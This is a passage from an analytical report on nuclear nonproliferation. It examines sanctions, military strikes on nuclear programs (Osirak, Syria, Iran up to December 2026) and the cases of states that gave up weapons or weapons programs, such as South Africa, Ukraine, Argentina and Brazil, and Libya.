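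The failures haven't changed the treaty's membership. The UN counted 191 members at the 2026 conference, the same as in 2015. Wan counts 190, probably because he leaves out North Korea, whose withdrawal some governments don't recognize. Even Iran took part in New York as a member and argued about the wording, though the United States and Israel had attacked it twice in less than a year.

Failures at the treaty's review conferences have no visible connection with which states build the bomb. The 1990 conference ended without a final document, yet South Africa, France, China, Argentina and Ukraine all joined the treaty over the next five years. The 2000 conference succeeded, but North Korea withdrew less than three years later. No member has built a bomb since the run of failed conferences began in 2015.

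This supports the view in the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) that a final document is the wrong way to judge the treaty, and that most members are still committed to it. Elbahtimy considers this kind of argument "self-soothing." He thinks a treaty's strength depends on its political authority, which three failed conferences have weakened. The membership list might not show this, because a government that loses faith in the treaty can stay in it and quietly improve its ability to build a bomb, which the treaty allows, and eleven years may be too short for the results to show. But if Kaplow is right that governments judge the treaty by whether other members keep their promises, a bomb built by Iran or South Korea would damage it far more than another conference without a final document.

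## Sanctions and military attack

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no punishments, so other governments decide whether to punish a state that tries to build a bomb. They have cut off trade and aid, and in a few cases bombed nuclear plants. Sanctions appear to have a poor record, since Pakistan, India and North Korea have all been under American sanctions and all have the bomb.

Sanctions and military attacks came too late to explain why Kennedy's figures for the early 1970s were too high. Congress passed the main American sanctions laws between 1976 and 1978, and Israel first bombed a nuclear reactor in 1981. Sanctions and attacks may help explain why so few states have tried to build the bomb since then.

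### Why the sanctions that governments impose usually fail

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions work mostly as a threat. Governments that expect sanctions and would suffer badly from them don't start weapons programs. Those that start one anyway either have little to lose from sanctions or want the bomb enough to accept almost any hardship, so imposing sanctions rarely persuades them to stop.

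The record can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten governments each value a bomb at 5.5 on some scale. On the same scale, the harm from sanctions would be 1 for the first government, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. A government gives up the bomb if the harm would be greater than the bomb's value, so sanctions can stop five of the ten.

| | Start a program | Give up under sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | End up with a bomb |
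|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 10 | 0 | none imposed | 10 |
| Sanctions that nobody expected | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Sanctions that everybody expected | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

In the example, sanctions prevent five bombs whether or not governments expect them. But when every government expects sanctions, they fail wherever they are imposed, so someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that sanctions were useless. The example also shows that imposed sanctions should work when a government depends heavily on the country imposing them and underestimated the risk. South Korea and Taiwan, which gave way to American pressure in the 1970s, had started their programs before the United States regularly punished such work.

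India's nuclear test in 1974 led Congress to make sanctions more likely. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off most American aid to countries that imported or exported enrichment technology without full international inspections. The Glenn amendment of 1977 did the same for reprocessing technology and added penalties for new countries that tested a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required most buyers of American nuclear technology to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. Presidents could waive some of these penalties, but they could no longer ignore a friendly country's program without having to justify it to Congress.

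Miller tested his argument using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting new ones. Only fairly isolated governments have tried to build the bomb since then. Hymans's list of dedicated weapons projects fits this pattern, since thirteen began before 1980 and four began later.

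It is hard to prove that the threat of sanctions deterred a state from seeking the bomb. States that depend on the United States often have its protection too, so they may have held back because they felt safe. Miller's comparison over time partly answers this objection, because American protection was much older than the sanctions laws and hadn't stopped South Korea or Taiwan from starting programs. But many governments also joined the NPT in the 1970s, and exporters tightened their controls. The timing supports Miller, but it can't fully separate the effect of the sanctions laws from these other changes.

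### Pakistan

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's program in 1972, four years before the first of these laws, so the laws couldn't have deterred him. He had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. Miller, who discusses Pakistan again in his book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), would not expect sanctions to have much effect on a government this determined.

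American pressure had one early success in 1978, when France backed out of a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant. By then A. Q. Khan was already buying parts for an enrichment plant, and in April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts." In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington amendment.

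In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified every year that the country didn't have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this until October 1990, when Bush refused, a year after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The United States stopped the aid and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for, but Pakistan kept its nuclear program.

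Pakistan tested its first nuclear devices in May 1998, seventeen days after India began a new series of tests. President Bill Clinton had offered Pakistan aid and weapons if it did not test. The tests triggered sanctions under the Glenn amendment, but Clinton began easing them within months. George W. Bush waived most of the rest in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

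Pakistan is good evidence that sanctions can't be relied on to stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence about what consistent sanctions could have done, because the United States suspended them for most of the decade in which Pakistan became able to build a bomb. The waivers also showed other governments that a country could escape punishment if the United States needed it badly enough, though few could expect a Soviet invasion of a neighboring country to make them that important.

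### The attack on China that never happened

Military attack can destroy a plant even if the government that owns it doesn't care about trade or aid. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Lavoy describes one plan for a joint attack with the Soviet Union, which Moscow rejected. In April 1963 General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, generally opposed bombing the sites, but he thought Soviet help might make China give in quickly instead of escalating. Another plan was a covert attack, possibly with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan.

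In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a China expert at the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking. He expected China to use it mainly as a deterrent. On September 15, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and John McCone, the director of the CIA, decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if the United States and China started fighting for some other reason.

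American officials also knew too little about the targets. Burr notes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that they did not know China had a working plant for enriching uranium to weapons grade, so an attack might have missed the material for its first bomb.

US officials still considered attacking China's nuclear facilities after the Chinese test. In December 1964 George Rathjens, an arms control official working with the Gilpatric Committee's staff, disagreed with Johnson's conclusion and argued that a successful attack could discourage other countries from building a bomb. The committee considered recommending an attack but left it out of its report.

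### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

Supporters of the strike think it kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the strike for making that war easier for the United States.

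In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor started a nuclear weapons program. Before the attack, she argues, Iraq was drifting toward the option of a bomb but had no organized program to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. After the attack, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention to work on a secret enrichment program. She concludes that the attack led Iraq to seek a bomb in earnest, but it also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method.

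The timing supports her, since the secret program began soon after the strike. But Saddam might have started one anyway once he had a working reactor and more trained scientists. The secret program also went so badly that the strike may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The strike made Iraq's work much harder to monitor, since inspectors would have visited Osirak regularly.

Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert on September 6, 2007. American officials said it was a reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was a reactor. Israel had first asked the United States to destroy it, but President George W. Bush declined, partly because his intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria also had a program to build the weapon itself.

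Syria cleared the site, and no public evidence shows that it rebuilt the reactor. Its project had depended heavily on North Korea, while Iraq had more money and scientists of its own. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that there had been a reactor and avoid retaliating. After civil war broke out in 2011, he would have struggled to restart the project.

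For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that both attacks and serious consideration of them were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies clashed, and when the target was highly autocratic. Their *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined whether such attacks slow proliferation.

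Comparing states that were attacked with states that weren't exaggerates the effect of force, partly because of another selection effect. Enemies bombed nuclear sites in Nazi Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none has built the bomb. The United States considered attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 but didn't, and both now have it. But China was too large to attack easily, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul, so the states that escaped attack were also better able to protect a program until it succeeded. Nazi Germany and Iraq also lost wars, which ended their programs more thoroughly than raids on particular plants did.

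### Iran, from the 2015 agreement to war

Iran has faced more of this pressure than any other state without a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped an organized weapons program in late 2003. But Iran kept expanding its ability to enrich uranium, and the UN began imposing sanctions in 2006. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's plants with computer attacks, and Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

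In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons typically use. Under these limits, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The limits were due to begin expiring in January 2026.

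President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in July 2019 and ended its extra monitoring in February 2021. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough material for a bomb, but American intelligence said that year that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Sanctions therefore worked better when Iran could end them by accepting limits than when the United States restored them despite an agreement.

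On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and they never saw the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on June 22 with more than 125 aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. The three sites it struck were declared to the IAEA and under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. A few days before the U.S. strikes, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

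According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and the 2015 agreement ended that October.

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, starting a much wider war and killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields among the targets. The attacks also hit nuclear facilities, but their effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb is unclear.

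In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. It also had to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In July, after new strikes by both sides, Trump said the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran*. The sixty-day period for negotiating a nuclear deal ended in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

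### What is known about Iran in December 2026

The largest uncertainty is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent before the June 2025 strikes, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes the stockpile is still in Iran but hasn't been able to check. In March 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that a little over 200 kilograms was probably underground at Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed where the rest is or how much survived.

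American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Neither the agency nor the US government has publicly described evidence of secret production elsewhere, but this is weak reassurance because inspectors can't visit the main sites.

Inspectors have had no access to the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Murphy reports that their only inspections in the quarter before mid-November 2026 were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while Trump is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. In early December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the country had no IAEA inspectors and that its leader had not authorized talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)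 from Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

In November the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, but China and Russia opposed the decision, so the Council is unlikely to act.

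Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November. Lawmakers had submitted a bill to leave it, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). A Fars report relayed by the Russian newspaper Парламентская газета (2026) quoted the head of parliament's national security committee on November 23 as saying that parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's leadership decided to withdraw.

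### Has coercion worked on Iran?

Coercion may have kept Iran from the bomb. Iran stopped its organized weapons program in 2003, soon after outsiders exposed its secret nuclear sites and the United States invaded neighboring Iraq. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement, and the bombing in 2025 destroyed plants that could have made material for a weapon within days. Preventing an Iranian bomb may also have prevented a Saudi one, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

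American estimates suggest that the bombing gained some time. Before June 2025 the estimated time Iran needed to build a bomb was three to six months, and afterward it was about nine to twelve, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report relayed by JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, despite months of further war. But American intelligence had also estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year. The estimates may rest on different assumptions, but if they are comparable, the bombing only restored roughly the delay that the agreement had provided. The agreement also included inspections, through which other governments could have learned if Iran started to build a bomb.

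The attacks may instead have encouraged governments to build a bomb sooner. Libya gave up its weapons program, and rebels backed by NATO bombing later overthrew and killed its ruler. North Korea built the bomb, and nobody has attacked it since. Iran stopped short of building one and kept its main enrichment plants under inspection, but its enemies bombed it. Other governments may conclude that they should build in secret and finish quickly, or that letting inspectors in gives an enemy a list of targets.

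There is some sign of this in Iran, where officials have raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. But the government has continued to say since February 2026 that it does not intend to build a weapon. No other government has publicly announced a decision to build one because of the attacks, though a government that decided to would probably keep it secret.

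The lesson may depend on how close a country is to the bomb. A country that is years away may decide that starting a program is too dangerous, much as Miller argues about sanctions, while one that is only months away may decide that waiting is more dangerous. Iraq hid and expanded its work after 1981, but it had to develop a way to make its own fissile material. Iran may already have enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, so if it also hides and expands its work, other governments could have much less time to find out.

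## States that gave up weapons or advanced programs

Bombing, sanctions and pressure from allies ended some weapons programs, but other governments stopped theirs with little outside pressure. Scholars call both cases nuclear reversal, a term that covers ending a weapons program or giving up existing weapons.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons that had been left on their territory and that they couldn't launch. The other governments that gave up programs stopped before they had a weapon, and several had barely begun.

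### The cases

An appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) gives dates for the nuclear programs of twenty-seven countries. Seventeen of them never got a bomb. The table includes fifteen of those seventeen, leaving out Iran and Syria because their cases were still unresolved in 2014, and adds South Africa and the three Soviet successor states. For the fifteen, the dates start with the first sign of military interest, sometimes long before any real weapons work.

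| Country | Dates | Stage reached | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | weapons dismantled 1990–91 | six weapons | fading threats, isolation, coming majority rule |
| Ukraine | weapons removed by 1996 | inherited weapons | aid, assurances and pressure |
| Kazakhstan | weapons removed by 1995 | inherited weapons | aid, assurances and pressure |
| Belarus | weapons removed by 1996 | inherited weapons | little wish to keep them |
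| Algeria | 1983–93 | explored, if that | pressure after a secret reactor came to light |
| Argentina | 1968–90 | secret enrichment plant | better relations with Brazil and the United States |
| Australia | 1956–61, 1967–72 | explored | change of leader, cost |
| Brazil | 1953–90 | secret enrichment program | better relations with Argentina and the United States |
| Egypt | 1955–67 | explored | no supplier, defeat in war |
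| Iraq | 1972–91 | pursued | war and inspections |
| Italy | 1957–58 | joint project with France and West Germany | France withdrew |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | pursued | deal with the United States and Britain |
| Romania | 1985–93 | a trace of plutonium | fall of the regime |
| South Korea | 1959–76 | pursued | American pressure |
| Sweden | 1954–69 | weapons research | domestic opposition |
| Switzerland | 1946–69 | explored | cost, the NPT |
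| Taiwan | 1967–77, 1987–88 | pursued | American pressure |
| West Germany | 1957–58 | joint project with France and Italy | France withdrew |
| Yugoslavia | 1954–61, 1974–87 | laboratory work on plutonium | unclear; slow progress and a weak economy |

Other lists differ. Van Hooft includes Norway among the countries that considered or started a program, but Monteiro and Debs leave it out. They also leave out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it would get a bomb but apparently never considered investing in one.

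Lists of states that gave up nuclear weapons or advanced programs may be too long. Ariel Levite, a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) that analysts often assumed a government wanted a weapon when it had little or no desire for one. He thinks much nuclear activity had other motives, even when it looked like weapons work. If he is right, some famous reversals were by governments that had never fully pursued a weapon.

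Australia, Yugoslavia, Taiwan and Iran each dropped the idea of building nuclear weapons and later returned to it. Iran's first effort ended with the fall of the Shah, and its second began in 1984.

### What makes governments stop

Levite had earlier given the United States most of the credit, arguing in *Never Say Never Again* that it created a political climate that encouraged governments to give up the bomb or hold back their programs. Many of them moved to hedging, which he places between pursuing a weapon and giving one up. He concludes that outsiders should mainly try to gain time, since a hedging government may still decide either way. His two arguments are somewhat in tension, because if many governments never much wanted the bomb, the United States had less persuading to do.

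Rupal Mehta also stresses outside influence in *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2019). Mehta uses case studies and statistics on all states with nuclear weapons activity to argue that governments are most likely to stop when they are offered rewards, face sanctions if they refuse, and know that military force is possible. The rewards help a leader end an expensive program without humiliation. Mehta also finds that a change of leader and a country's relationship with the United States affect whether this works.

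Vivek Thangam, who reviewed the book for an American air force journal, points out that Mehta's data record only whether sanctions existed, not how severe they were. He also notes that fear of attack is one reason governments want the bomb. A threat of attack could therefore help end one program and help start another, and a study of existing programs would capture only the first effect.

### South Africa

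South Africa mined its own uranium and learned to enrich it. Lavoy dates its work on "peaceful" nuclear explosives to the 1960s and a crash bomb program to 1973. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and the resulting pressure made South Africa call off the test. But South Africa kept building bombs, and by 1989 it had six that aircraft could drop and was working on a seventh.

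South Africa's government said it built the bomb because of the Soviet threat. When Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Marxist governments took power in both countries, and Cuban troops with Soviet weapons arrived in Angola. Apartheid had left South Africa with no ally it could count on. Officials hoped to use their six bombs to frighten the United States into intervening, rather than to win a war. If an invasion threatened, they would first tell Western governments privately about the weapons and then, if necessary, test one openly.

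Angola alone could hardly have justified a South African bomb. On the index of national strength that Monteiro and Debs use, South Africa was about seven times as strong as Angola, the largest advantage over an adversary in their data. The case for a bomb depended on the threat from the Soviet Union and Cuba, and on the fear that nobody would help South Africa against them.

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and decided within months to end its nuclear weapons program. In February 1990 he ordered the weapons dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. He did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

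De Klerk said that the threat had gone. In December 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa had agreed to independence for Namibia. The Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Many observers suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC). The order to dismantle them came in the same month that de Klerk legalized the ANC and released Nelson Mandela, and officials destroyed most of the program's technical papers before outsiders could see them.

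But South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, and Mandela's government inherited it. If the main aim had been to keep the ANC from ever having a bomb, the previous government would probably have sold or diluted the uranium. The end of the threat best explains why South Africa could do without the weapons, while the coming change of government may explain the hurry and secrecy. Mehta's argument fits less well because, although de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, no foreign government negotiated concessions in exchange for the six bombs.

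The IAEA then had to verify that South Africa had built only six bombs. Its inspectors had begun checking the country's nuclear material in 1991, and weapons specialists joined them after de Klerk's speech. They compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, visited the buildings where workers had made the bombs, and watched as South Africa made the Kalahari test shafts unusable. The missing papers made this harder, and nobody can reconstruct an old plant's output exactly. In 1993 the agency reported no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete.

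The inspectors could reach that conclusion because South Africa let them go wherever they asked, which North Korea refused to do in the same year.

### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, including about 1,900 strategic warheads for missiles and bombers that could reach the United States. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also had thousands of shorter-range weapons on their territory, but Russia had removed them all by May 1992.

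| Country | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Joined the NPT | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | about 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | about 1,400 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | about 80 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could not fire the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Moscow kept the launch codes, and an agreement of December 1991 gave Russia's president the decision to use the weapons, though he was supposed to get the other three leaders' consent. Ukraine took over the bases within its borders and had the troops there swear loyalty to it, which gave it custody of the weapons. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research center, notes that Ukraine could have developed them into an independent nuclear program.

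Ukraine had skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, and with enough time it could probably have bypassed the controls on at least some of the Soviet warheads left on its territory. Keeping a force in working order would have been harder. Warheads have parts that wear out, and Russia had the plants that serviced and replaced them. Ukraine couldn't produce fissile material and had no test site. The long-range missiles were also poorly suited to hitting nearby targets in Russia.

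Ukraine would have had to build this industry during hyperinflation, probably without Western aid and with a real risk that Russia would try to seize the weapons first. So in 1994 it gave up a large stock of bomb material and a possible route to a small arsenal some years later, rather than a working deterrent. Most governments in the table had less than that.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because it couldn't defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no Western state would guarantee its safety. He was right on both points. His critics replied that a Ukrainian attempt to take control of the weapons could start the war the weapons were meant to prevent.

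Ukraine's reasons for giving up the weapons are disputed. In 1990, four years after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, its parliament declared that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Sagan uses Ukraine as an example of his norms model, since its leaders wanted to join the respectable states of Europe rather than the outcasts. But by 1993 many members of parliament were having second thoughts and demanded money and security guarantees first. A norm that Ukraine had already declared in 1990 can't explain why it then bargained for so long.

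The bargain was therefore important. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the warheads, and the United States agreed to help pay for dismantling the missiles. Washington had also made clear that good relations depended on Ukraine giving up the weapons. This matches Mehta's combination of rewards and pressure, though the United States did not threaten force. Belarus and Kazakhstan needed less persuading. Belarus showed little interest in keeping the weapons, and in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests, a large popular movement opposed them.

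### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On December 5, 1994, Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan got similar documents. The three nuclear-armed states promised Ukraine that they would:

1. respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defense or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
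3. refrain from economic coercion aimed at subordinating its sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help it if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

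None of the signatories to the Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because the United States used "guarantees" for its commitments to allies, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees. The signatories promised to seek Security Council action only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and Russia could have vetoed any such action.

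Russia broke the first two promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight, so they didn't break the memorandum by staying out of the war. Both sent Ukraine weapons, though it didn't require them to. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum as president, said he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to disarm.

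A nuclear-armed Ukraine might have deterred the invasion, but keeping the weapons would also have carried risks in the twenty years before 2014, such as a Russian attack in the 1990s while Ukraine was still trying to gain control of the warheads. Ukraine might also have lost the Western aid and trade it gained in those years. The memorandum's weakness is clearer than the case for keeping the bomb, since Ukraine might have held out for a stronger promise, though no Western government showed any willingness to give one.

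### Argentina and Brazil

Monteiro and Debs find little evidence that Argentina and Brazil were rivals. The usual account is that they were, and that they moved toward the bomb under military rule and stopped when civilians took power. But the two countries had last fought directly in 1828. In the 1960s they opposed the NPT together, because they thought it would keep them dependent on the nuclear powers for technology. In 1973 Argentina bought a Canadian reactor and turned down a German offer that included enrichment technology, which a government in a hurry to build a bomb would probably have wanted.

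Both countries did start secret enrichment programs in the late 1970s, after new American laws cut off supplies of enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT. Argentina's plant, which became public in 1983, was working toward uranium enriched to 20 percent, which suited the country's plans for nuclear submarines but was well below the level weapons typically use.

A secret memorandum to Brazil's president in 1985 listed "peaceful nuclear devices" among the aims of the country's nuclear program. In 1984 the air force had proposed setting one off in March 1985, just before the first civilian president in two decades took office, to celebrate the military regime's achievements. President João Figueiredo, a general, refused because he feared the foreign reaction and saw no benefit to Brazil's security. The historian Carlo Patti, whom Monteiro and Debs quote, concludes that Brazil wanted to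 be able to build a bomb but did not want to build one, a strategy Levite calls hedging.

Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve under military rule. The two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and Brazil took a friendly line toward Argentina during the Falklands War in 1982. The civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil went much further. They set up a joint nuclear committee in 1985, and from 1987 each visited nuclear plants that the other's country had kept closed to outsiders. But Brazil's secret program continued under Sarney. Fernando Collor de Mello shut it down in 1990, and in November of that year he and Argentina's Carlos Menem renounced nuclear tests and promised to let each other's inspectors in.

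Menem and Collor both wanted closer ties with the United States and more foreign trade, which fits Solingen's theory better than it fits a simple contrast between generals and civilians. The Brazilian armed forces still didn't end all their nuclear work at once. In September 1991 the army revealed that it was designing a reactor evidently meant to produce plutonium, according to Sublette, who runs a reference site on nuclear weapons.

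In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries too. Mutual inspection kept the two governments from growing more afraid of each other's bomb while both could enrich uranium, and it reassured Washington. But it can't explain why they decided to stop, since they barely feared each other's bomb in the first place. As NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* points out, both countries abandoned their programs before they accepted binding limits. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil only in 1998.

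Argentina and Brazil both kept their nuclear expertise. Both can still enrich uranium, and Brazil is still working on a nuclear-powered submarine. Keeping this expertise probably made it easier to stop weapons-related work, because a government gives up less when it could start again later.

### Libya

Muammar Qaddafi wanted the bomb from about 1970, at first to give Libya a bigger role in the conflict with Israel. According to Monteiro and Debs, by the 1980s he mainly wanted it to discourage American intervention. The United States bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, after a Libyan-ordered attack in Berlin killed American soldiers.

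After three decades, Libya had made very little progress toward a bomb. In 1997 it bought twenty complete centrifuges and parts for about two hundred more from A. Q. Khan's network, and it later ordered ten thousand of a better model. Only a fraction of the parts for these had arrived by 2003, and much of the equipment was still in crates. Libya also had drawings of a warhead, but inspectors found no sign that it had started to build one. Libya said it had never enriched uranium. ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought it was years away from a weapon.

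Libyan officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, the month of the invasion of Iraq. In October the two countries had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. On December 19 Qaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs and his longer-range missiles. American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. It did not publicly promise to defend Qaddafi or leave him in power.

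Bush administration officials said that the invasion of Iraq had frightened Qaddafi into giving in. The timing supports them, but Monteiro and Debs report that after a strategic review in 1990–91, Libya offered several times to end the program in return for normal relations with the West. When its offers failed, it stepped up its nuclear work. Fear of invasion may explain when Qaddafi made the deal, and the ship's capture left him less to hide, but sanctions had given him a reason to want a deal long before.

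Libya is the best case for Mehta's argument, because rewards, sanctions and a believable threat of force were all present. It also shows how a failing program makes a deal easier, since Qaddafi traded away an expensive one that might never have worked.

Rebels overthrew Qaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO bombing, and killed him that October. Perhaps a bomb would have saved him, as people often say, but he probably would not have had one by then even without the deal. Libya had achieved almost nothing in thirty-three years, and he would have had less than eight more to turn crates of parts into a weapon. Pakistan, with far more capable scientists, had needed more than twice that long. Khan's network was also collapsing by early 2004, though Libya's own disclosures helped to end it.

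### The lesson other governments draw

Neither Ukraine nor Libya gave up a bomb it could have used. Ukraine lacked the launch codes for the weapons on its territory, and much of Libya's equipment was still unassembled in crates. But other governments may not care about these details, and may notice only that both countries disarmed and that foreign forces later attacked them.

North Korea has publicly cited Libya as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, its foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country defenseless before an invasion. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, state media said that Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi had fallen because they gave up their nuclear programs. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed in 2018 that North Korea disarm as Libya had, a senior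 North Korean diplomat, Kim Kye Gwan, rejected the comparison, saying that Libya had only been at the beginning of its nuclear development, while North Korea already had weapons.

These statements are weaker evidence than they look. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, five years before Qaddafi's death, so his death can't explain why it built the bomb. A government that never meant to disarm would also have found Libya a convenient excuse. Kim's remark shows that North Korean officials knew how little Libya had surrendered. At most, Libya's experience gave them more reason to keep their weapons.

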